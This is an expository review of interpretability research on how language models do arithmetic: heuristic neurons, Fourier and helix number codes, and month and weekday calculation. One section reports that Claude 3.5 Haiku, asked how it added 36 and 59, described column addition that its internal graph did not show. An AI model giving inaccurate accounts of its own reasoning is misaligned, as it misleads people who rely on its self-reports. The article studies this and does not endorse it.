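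This is good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for particular problems, but weaker evidence about how those neurons work together. The rule for direct heuristics already favours neurons that promote the correct answer, so removing them should do damage whether they act independently or as parts of a more organised procedure.

### Why the model still makes mistakes

A bag of heuristics could fail on a problem because too few heuristics cover it, much as a lookup table fails when an entry is missing. It could also fail because the heuristics that cover the problem have too weak an effect, either because they activate weakly or because their output adds little to the correct token's logit.

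To compare these explanations, Nikankin and colleagues took 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved and 50 that it got wrong. For each problem, they counted the matching heuristic neurons and added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the correct answer's score. On average, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, but the total increase in the correct answer's score was slightly smaller.

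The model had plenty of relevant detectors for the sums it got wrong, but their combined effect was too weak, so these errors don't look like gaps in a table. Counting the detectors that cover a sum is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will get it right.

I would not put too much weight on the second half of the result, though.

The sample was small and the difference was slight. The researchers also measured only the push towards the correct answer, but the model makes a mistake when another answer scores higher. Problems with many matching neurons may also have many neurons that favour nearby wrong answers, which the researchers didn't measure.

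All these mistakes occurred on small numbers. The study included no number above 300 and no answer too large for a single token, so it doesn't show what the range neurons do when a sum passes 1,000. They might stop activating or stay active, or other neurons might take over. All four models also use tokens that can hold several digits, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

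### How the heuristics develop during training

A model might start with heuristics and later replace them with something better, or the reverse. Nikankin and colleagues checked this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model from different points in training. They examined 13 copies, from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic reasonably well, to the final one at step 143,000.

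The final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually during training. Earlier versions of the model also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but those that lasted to the end of training accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. At every stage, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on problems the model had previously solved. The researchers found no sign that a different mechanism did the arithmetic early in training and then faded.

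However, the finished Pythia model gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its training history shows how heuristics accumulate in a model that never became reliable at arithmetic, but we can't infer from it whether a stronger model would later replace them with a general procedure.

### Two paths to 36 + 59

In March 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) described a similar mechanism in a commercial model, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Instead of neurons, the researchers used 30 million learned features from a second network trained to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. For each prompt, they drew a graph showing which features raise or lower others. Because the imitation is imperfect, they treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

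The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. On the rough path, features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

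The rough path therefore handles the carry and only has to be accurate to within about 5. If it had produced 89 instead of 92, the answer would have been 85.

Lindsey and colleagues call features such as "6 plus 9" lookup table features, and compare them to the single-digit addition table that people memorise. It may seem wasteful to have separate entries for 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8 when one detector for "ends in 5" would do. But a simple unit can't detect such a property in one step. Suppose that a unit adds a reading of the first number, g(a), to a reading of the second, h(b), and fires when the total is above zero. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

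g(1) + h(4) > 0 and g(2) + h(3) > 0.

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

[g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the unit also fires for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. Such a unit can detect sums of 5 or more, but not sums of exactly 5. Detecting exactly 5 requires an intermediate step, which a table of narrow cases can provide. This argument applies to the features in Anthropic's second network and to plain ReLU neurons. Gated neurons can avoid this limit because they multiply two readings.

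Changing the features had roughly the effects that the graph predicted. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate paths supply the two digits. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, whose last digit is harder to explain.

### The same features in other kinds of text

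The "6 plus 9" feature covers a narrow set of numbers but appears in varied contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found many texts that activated it without containing an explicit sum. One was a table of astronomical observations in which each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest period had started at minute 6, and the feature was active where the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by regular steps.

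The most surprising examples were academic references. In one, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives 1995. The graph showed features for journals founded around 1960 and several of the features from 36 + 59. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

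A stored entry can thus be useful even when the text contains no plus sign. This matters for generalisation because an input can contain ordinary numbers in an unfamiliar context. Something else in the model still has to detect that the context calls for addition and pick out the right numbers. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does this across so many kinds of text. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also identifies neurons shared between tasks. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 28 neurons matter for plain sums, and they include all 16 that matter for calculations with months.

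A model can use the result of the same lookup as a final answer or as an intermediate step. For example, Claude correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 plus 5 push towards the answer 9, but features that recognise the form of the expression lead the model to multiply 9 by 3.

### The model's description of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described column addition, including the carried 1, but the graph for the answer in that conversation showed the same rough and exact paths as before.

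Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain addition from explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of adding numbers. The graphs capture only part of what the model does, so they can't completely rule out a carrying step. Even if there is one, the model's explanation leaves out the rough path, for which there is direct evidence.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models accurately described some of their internal states, though not consistently. But asking a model how it did a sum is not a reliable way to find out whether it used a general algorithm.

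### Symbols, word problems and code

Anthropic's examples show that a feature *can* be used in several kinds of text. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested more systematically whether the same neurons handle arithmetic written in symbols, word problems and Python code. They used Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and only problems whose answers fit in one token.

Accuracy depended heavily on the format of the problem. On 2,520 multiplications, the smallest model got 21% right when they were written as symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% as code. The largest model got 75%, 65% and 97% respectively. Accuracy may vary because each format has its own arithmetic circuit, and some circuits are better than others.

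To test this, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format. They used a fast approximation to select 2,000 candidates per layer, then measured each candidate's effect by patching it. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in all three formats, while removing equally many random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers was nearly enough for addition and subtraction if the researchers drew them from the top 100 to 500 in each format. Multiplication and division needed more. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, so these tests provide little evidence about how the model reads the problem.

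The researchers copied activity from successful runs into failed ones. Copying the overlap of roughly the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors on symbolic problems, and 80–85% of the multiplication errors. It corrected about 90% of the division errors when the activity came from word problems. When the activity came from code, the division results were less consistent and got worse as the researchers copied more neurons. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

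Given these results, the model is unlikely to use a separate circuit for each format, at least in its later layers. The error may instead come from how earlier parts of the model process the problem and pass on the numbers, but the experiment can't show exactly where the calculation went wrong.

Naganna and colleagues also applied the 60% matching rule in each format to see whether the shared neurons kept the same role. In the largest model, 54% of the labelled addition neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operations, the figure was 20% to 25%. Partial agreement was much more common. Some of the mismatches may be trivial, since a neuron that scores 61% in one format and 59% in another gets the label only in the first, even though its behaviour is nearly the same in both. The evidence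 that the formats share neurons is therefore stronger than the evidence that each neuron does exactly the same job in all of them.

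## Do the arithmetic neurons together amount to an algorithm?

Several research groups have studied the same kind of small sums as Nikankin and colleagues and reached a different conclusion. They argue that a model stores each number as a set of positions on repeating waves and adds two numbers by adding their positions. If so, the neurons that look like separate heuristics would be parts of one arithmetic procedure.

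### Adding positions on a wave

A Fourier feature records where a number *n* falls on a wave of period *T*, using two quantities:

cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*).

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and the point moves 1/*T* of the way round each time *n* grows by 1. When the period *T* is 10, the point's position therefore gives the last digit of *n*.

To add *a* and *b*, the model needs the point for *a* + *b*. Adding the coordinates of the two points doesn't give it, but a rule from school trigonometry does. With α = 2π*a*/*T* and β = 2π*b*/*T*,

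cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

The rule is the same for every pair of numbers. For 47 + 38 on the wave of period 10, 47 is seven tenths of the way round, at (−0.309, −0.951), and 38 is eight tenths, at (0.309, −0.951). The cosine for the sum is −0.096 − 0.904 = −1, and the sine is −0.294 + 0.294 = 0. The point (−1, 0) is halfway round, where the numbers ending in 5 are.

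One wave isn't enough to identify the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found waves with six different periods in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives each number's position on each wave, counting from zero in steps of one.

| Period | 47 | 38 | Combined position | 85 | 185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5, the same as 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 15, the same as 5 | 5 | 5 |
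| 20 | 7 | 18 | 25, the same as 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 47 | 38 | 85, the same as 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 100 | 47 | 38 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The model then has to turn these positions into an answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) writes out this step for a small network trained on modular multiplication. Applied to ordinary addition, the score of a possible answer *c* is

score(*c*) = the sum over all periods *T* of A_T × cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*T*),

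where A_T is the strength of the wave. If every strength is 1, the answer 85 scores 6, because all six cosines equal 1. The answer 84 scores only 3.06. The closest rivals between 0 and 184 are 5, 25, 45, 65, 105, 125, 145 and 165, which score 3.5 each.

The short waves provide precision. On the wave of period 100 alone, 85 would score 1 and 84 would score 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. On the wave of period 2, the two numbers are at opposite points.

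However, 185 also scores 6, because all six periods divide 100. This is called aliasing. To distinguish 85 from 185, the model needs some other information about size, such as a wave with a longer period. The same ambiguity appears in Llama-3.1-8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that copying the model's internal sum for "six months after August" into an addition prompt raised the probability of 114 along with that of 14.

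### What happens when the waves are removed

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) provided the first detailed evidence for this account in a pre-trained language model, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They took GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, with questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". They kept a random tenth of the examples for testing, and the model answered 99.74% of those correctly. A table of the training sums would have missed at least a fifth of the test examples, even if it treated 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 as one entry.

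Zhou and colleagues then measured which numbers each layer promoted. For 15 + 93, the feed-forward part of layer 33 promoted even numbers, while many other layers promoted numbers close to the answer, 108. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's top prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct answer. The researchers broke the scores down into waves and found that those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were unusually strong. For this sum, the five strongest waves were enough to identify 108.

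A strong wave could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use. To check, the researchers filtered out either the short waves (periods up to about 10) or the long ones and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From feed-forward layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the account. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. It missed by less than 6 when the attention layers lacked short waves.

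These results show that the model needs both rough size and exact remainders, but not that it combines them by trigonometry. A bag of range and last-digit heuristics would also get the size wrong in one case and the last digit wrong in the other. Both accounts also predict the errors of the models that Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune, where 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and all of GPT-4's were off by a multiple of 10.

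The waves come from training on ordinary text. A GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch reached 94.44% accuracy but showed no sign of them, and its errors were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it number vectors from a pre-trained model and kept them fixed.

### The helix and the clock

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) presents the strongest case that the neurons together amount to an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

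Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a model represents a number *a* as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

stream vector for *a* ≈ C × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The formula describes each number with nine quantities, while GPT-J's vector for the number has 4,096 entries.

To test the helix formula, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in the activity for the right one. Patching in the model's real activity raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer, while patching in the helix formula's version raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the remaining 20%,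 which would be unlikely if the model used a separate arbitrary code for each number.

The researchers call the proposed addition method the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. About 1% of the model's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to get 80% of the prompts right. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted combinations of waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

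Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identity for the middle step, but they could not isolate that calculation. Other rules are possible. For example, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a "Pizza" circuit in small networks that adds the two points' coordinates, after which later layers do the rest.

Finding waves at the start and end of the calculation doesn't rule out a lookup table in between. A wave of period 10 has only 10 positions, so a table would need only 100 entries to cover every pair of positions for the two numbers being added. The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks much like one of those entries.

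GPT-J's mistakes provide a little more evidence. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too small by 10 and 27.9% too large by 10. A failure to carry would make answers too small by 10, but only when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common in such sums. They attribute the errors to how the model reads out the answer, because the final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the correct answer also score highly.

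To test why a model would use circles, they also fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors. The line fit very closely (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. A small error in position along the line is enough to make the sum wrong.

### Digits as circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe a similar code in terms of digits. They trained probes to read each digit of a number as a point on its own circle. In base 10, the probes recovered all the digits of unseen numbers 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, which gives every digit its own token. The rate was below 20% in most other bases, and below 1% when the probes read the whole value from a single circle.

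This code and the wave code overlap heavily, so a probe that finds one code will tend to find the other. The circle for the last digit is the wave of period 10. The circle for the tens digit places 47 at 0.4 of a turn, while the wave of period 100 places it at 0.47. Adding a circle for the hundreds digit would also distinguish 85 from 185, but not from 1,085.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles by moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a close one in about half. A random replacement would be right 0.1% of the time, so the circles do affect its answers. But most edits did not produce the exact number, and Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms.

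### Which representations do models share?

Different models represent numbers in similar ways. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and found that they all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Probes based on waves also read numbers from ordinary sentences with more than 90% accuracy in most layers and models.

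Finding similar waves in all these models doesn't show that they have learned the same arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, in much older word vectors, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. Such a count can't add, and its waves presumably reflect how often people write round numbers.

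Fu and colleagues added a stricter test, in which a linear probe had to sort numbers by their remainder. They trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and scored the probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For remainders after division by 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer but scored no better than chance.

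They also proved that a strong wave is necessary for this kind of sorting but not sufficient. The idea of the proof is to split a number *n* into its last digit *r* and the number of complete tens *m*, and represent it by the single quantity A*r* + B*m*. If B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit are close together. If A and B are both 1, 47 becomes 7 + 4 = 11 and 38 becomes 8 + 3 = 11, so they are indistinguishable. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases because its strength depends only on A.

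The content of the training text also matters. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each training passage with numbers from another passage, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, the score fell to chance. The waves were still present after both changes. The tokenizer has an effect too, at least in models trained only on addition.

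This criticism applies to conclusions drawn from the waves' strength alone. It is a weaker objection to the filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL and the helix patches, because those changed the model's answers. Large pre-trained models also pass the stricter test, with nearly perfect scores for periods 2, 5 and 10 in models of up to 671 billion parameters.

One exception is OLMo 2 32B. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found that its input vectors barely follow the wave pattern, yet the model got only 0.05% of the paper's additions wrong. Its later layers might still build waves, but it evidently doesn't need them in its input vectors. In Llama 3 1B, however, the pattern seems to help. The probe misread four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999), and adjusting their vectors to fit the waves reduced errors on additions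 involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%.

The most serious exception comes from *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026), which searched two models for a small set of directions that control the answer to a sum. In Llama3.1-8B, the 11 directions closest to the waves gave about 84% of the full set's effect. In Google's Gemma4-12B-it, they gave about 23% and the other 11 gave only 7%, so getting the full effect required changing both groups together. Setting the waves directly produced the intended answer 52% of the time in Llama but only about 5% of the time in Gemma, which is roughly chance for Gemma. Gemma also has periodic patterns, but they explain much less about how it arrives at the answer.

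One possible reason is that Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, so just before the answer it has to predict only the first digit. The wave account holds for Llama, but that doesn't mean it holds for other models.

### Do the two readings conflict?

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires for numbers ending in 8 responds to one position on the wave of period 10. The neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place promotes answers such as 163 and 464, which are one step apart on the wave of period 100. Modulo and digit-pattern heuristics of this kind are single neurons' responses to parts of a wave with a short or medium period.

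Range heuristics need more than a short-period wave. If a neuron depended only on the wave of period 100 and fired for results between 150 and 180, it would also fire for 50 to 80 and 250 to 280. To fire for only one range between 0 and 300, it must use a longer wave or some other measure of size, such as the straight line in the helix. GPT-2-XL has a wave of period 520, whose broad peak favours numbers near the answer. A range neuron could correspond to one section of such a peak.

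Studies of individual neurons give evidence for this translation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that important neurons in GPT-J often promote answers spaced at intervals equal to the period of the wave they read. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports the same match between input and output periods for 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which the model also uses to calculate with dates and times.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves exist, but they reply to Zhou and colleagues that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism with many other features and heuristics, some of which rely on the waves. They also point out that Zhou and colleagues mainly studied a model fine-tuned on addition. This objection is much weaker now that Kantamneni and Tegmark have found the helix in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two models that Nikankin and colleagues also examined.

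The point about other features has better support. Some heuristics don't match the usual waves, such as the multiplication neuron that responds to multiples of 13. The helix also explains other operations less well than addition. For multiplying by 1.5, it had an effect of 5.16, compared with 6.65 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions and 7.86 for the real activity. Even for addition, it fits the sum less well in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the gated neurons let Llama use additional methods.

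Researchers still disagree about how the neurons work together. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron's contribution makes sense on its own. In the wave account, each neuron contributes an arrow on the circle, and the arrows from neurons with the same period must add up to one that points to the right position, even if no single arrow does.

Amplifying a single neuron could help distinguish between the two possibilities. If the neuron adds support for a set of answers that includes the correct one, doubling its activity should do little harm. If it contributes one of several vectors that are added together, doubling it should move the sum away from the correct position and shift the answer in a predictable direction.

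### What would count as an algorithm?

An adding procedure based on waves would be more than a lookup table, because one rule would cover every pair of numbers. To show that a model uses such a procedure, researchers need evidence that it represents numbers according to a formula, that changing a number's position changes the answer accordingly, and that the same rule combines every pair. For addition in GPT-J, there is good evidence for the first two but none yet for the third, so it is plausible but not established that the neurons together amount to an algorithm.

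Even if that rule were found, the procedure would not be a general algorithm. The trigonometric identity is true for numbers of any size, but the model can apply it only to the waves it has. A model whose longest wave has a period of 100 could apply the identity perfectly to 147 + 38 and still confuse 185 with 85. It has to learn another wave for each extra digit, whereas column addition handles longer numbers by repeating the same steps.

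A rough linear measure of size could extend the range, because an estimate of the total accurate to within about 50 is enough to choose between 85 and 185. But in GPT-J, the main direction that tracks size jumps sharply at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers differently, even though it has single tokens for numbers up to 361. A method that is correct for two-digit numbers could therefore fail on larger ones because it can't use their representation.

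## How do language models calculate with months, hours and years?

To find the month six months after August, a model has to add six and wrap around past December to February. Months, weekdays and hours repeat in cycles of 12, 7 and 24, while the waves that models use for ordinary numbers have periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A model could have a separate method for each cycle, or add in base ten as usual and then convert the result.

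### Weekdays in a circle

The way models represent these words suggests that they use separate methods. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of learned features that point in similar directions. In both models, one group placed the days of the week on a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

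When tested on questions such as "Two days from Monday is", Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. A model can therefore represent days and months in circles and still be unable to calculate with them.

In Mistral and Llama, however, the circle affects the answer. The researchers took the activation at the word for the starting day, moved it to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Later layers evidently use the position on the circle to determine the starting day.

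If the model also did the sum on the circle, it would add six months by making half a turn, which leads from August to February. "Four months after November" would then be as easy as "four months after January", because a circle has no first month.

The circle of weekdays may not work as a continuous scale of time. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday in Mistral 7B and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found no sign that the model uses them. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at a train's departure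 time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer. The model's output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved the activation towards the centre rather than around the circle. These results fit seven stored entries arranged in order better than they fit a continuous scale. But weekdays are themselves separate items, and the researchers caution that continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

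### First 14, then February

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, from May 2026, tested the rotation idea in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with offsets of up to two full cycles. For offsets within one cycle, the model got 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions right.

To find where the model combines its two inputs, the researchers searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carry each input, and copied only those directions from one prompt to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. At the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, these swaps worked at least 93% of the time for all three cycles. Just after it, the same swaps worked much less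 often, but the researchers could swap the result instead. The model therefore does the main step of the calculation in that layer. Yet probes could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

The researchers used patching to examine the intermediate result. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January. Patched sums produced the predicted month about as often as Llama normally answers month questions correctly. Across all three cycles, they produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

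In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" both lead to March, but the first produced 3 and the second 15. A circle of twelve months would give 3 and 15 the same position, so the model can't yet have been using one. The copied activity also never made the name of a month more likely. At this stage the model has computed a number in base ten, which it turns into a month only in later layers.

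### The 28 shared neurons

The addition step depends mostly on the same 28 neurons that the model uses for plain sums, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. They form six groups, one for each of the model's waves, and none of the waves has a period of 7, 12 or 24. The two neurons with period 2 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

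Many of the 28 combine the inputs using the two readings of a gated neuron. In questions about hours, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other reading responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The neuron therefore responds strongly to "six hours after 15:00", much like an entry in a small table of remainders.

But only six neurons have period 5, too few to give each of the 25 possible pairs of remainders its own entry. Instead, the neurons' arrows add up to one that points roughly to the right position, as the wave account predicts. For "four hours after 18:00", this happens on the circles for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 at once, and together they indicate 22. This is more direct evidence for wave-based arithmetic than the work on GPT-J provided, because it shows individual neurons helping to combine the two numbers.

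Switching the neurons off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When they were the only active neurons in the layer's feed-forward part, accuracy was still 86%. The other tasks showed the same pattern (the unmodified scores differ by up to four points from those in the study's main test):

| Task, with offsets up to one cycle | Unmodified | Without the 28 neurons | With only these 28 in layer 18 | Chance |
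|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

All the other layers kept working in these tests, so the 28 neurons are not the whole mechanism. When these neurons worked alone, most of the extra errors in plain addition came from sums of two large numbers. The researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

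Signals other than the waves may also matter. The researchers used probes trained only on plain addition to set the waves to the positions for a different sum, and on average the model's answer moved to the matching month. But they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, and the method largely failed on some questions, including "three months after January".

### Correct sums, wrong months

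The model did much worse when the answer lay beyond the end of a cycle. The table shows accuracy by the length of the offset and by the size of the sum before conversion to a month or day, counting January and Monday as 1.

| Task | Offset up to one cycle | Longer offset | Sum within first cycle | Sum in second cycle | Sum in third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 68% | 31% |
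| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Rotation around a circle doesn't predict this pattern, because it works the same way from every starting month. Long offsets are difficult partly because of the same problem, since adding more than twelve months always takes the sum past 12.

Most of the model's errors on month questions seem to arise after the addition. October is month 10, so "twenty months after October" gives 30, which should become June. The researchers took month questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied the hidden result into addition prompts. The model then produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The rate across all month questions was also a little over 60%, counting answers that were too high by 100, so the sum was about as easy to recover when the model failed as it was in general.

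A lookup table for the last step would explain much of this. It would map numbers to months, such as 8 to August and 14 to February. Ordinary text often numbers the months from 1 to 12 but hardly ever calls February month 14, so the model would have had little training on the higher entries. It could then compute 30 correctly and still have no reliable entry for it.

A rule that subtracts 12 until the result is small enough could also become less accurate as the sum grows, but probably not this quickly. If one subtraction works 68% of the time, two in a row should work about 46% of the time, but the model scored only 31% in the third cycle. For hours, the same calculation predicts 66%, and the model scored 18%. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the two subtractions fail independently. A rule that can subtract only once would fit these results about as well as a table.

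Some of the other evidence also favours a table. The model did worse on explicit questions of the form "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?" than on the equivalent questions about months, so it probably doesn't use one general remainder operation everywhere. But when it got large sums wrong, it tended to be off by a constant amount. A table with unrelated gaps would not produce that pattern unless neighbouring entries interfered with one another.

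Aliasing better explains the echo at plus 100, because the echo appeared in addition prompts, which don't require the model to convert anything to a month. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit for sums this small.

A conversion table also would not explain why wording matters so much. Accuracy on months fell from 81% to 51% when the question asked about a birthday, and to 19% when it asked when a pregnant woman would give birth. The months and offsets were the same, so the problem is how the model handles the context.

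*Arithmetic in the Wild* did not analyse how the model converts sums to months, so a table for that step remains a hypothesis. It could be tested by copying a sum like 50 into a month question. A true remainder rule would give February, while a table without an entry for 50 would give no consistent answer. When the researchers copied sums into month questions, they went no higher than two cycles.

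Weekdays are harder to interpret because they have no standard numbering. When the researchers copied weekday results into addition prompts, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. The researchers have no firm explanation for this offset, which makes the division of weekday sums into cycles less certain. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so a question like "four months before July" may work differently.

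### How GPT-2 compares two years

Years don't repeat as months do, but a model often has to put them in order. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), an early study of this, tested GPT-2 on short sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid ending. On average, the total probability GPT-2 gave to valid endings was 82 percentage points higher than the total for invalid ones. The probabilities rose sharply just after the starting year and fell again 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because few wars in the training text lasted longer.

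Attention heads copy the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the last four feed-forward layers do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 directly raise the scores of later years, while layer 11 mainly raises the scores of the next fifty or so. This circuit still achieved about 90% of the original performance when the rest of the model received a sentence with 01 as the starting year.

No single neuron in layer 10 can make the comparison, because the correct pattern of scores depends on the starting year and each neuron's pattern is fixed. But the ten most important neurons together roughly produce the right answer, raising the scores of years after the start and lowering the scores of years before it. Adding more neurons makes the boundary sharper. This is very similar to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described a year later.

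The same circuit works in some other contexts, such as the price range of a luxury good. It also operates on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it shouldn't, and GPT-2 still gives later years higher probability even though the answer should be earlier. GPT-2 makes a similar mistake with years BC, where the numbers should go down. For "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 uses other components and repeats 32, although the circuit could have produced a correct answer.

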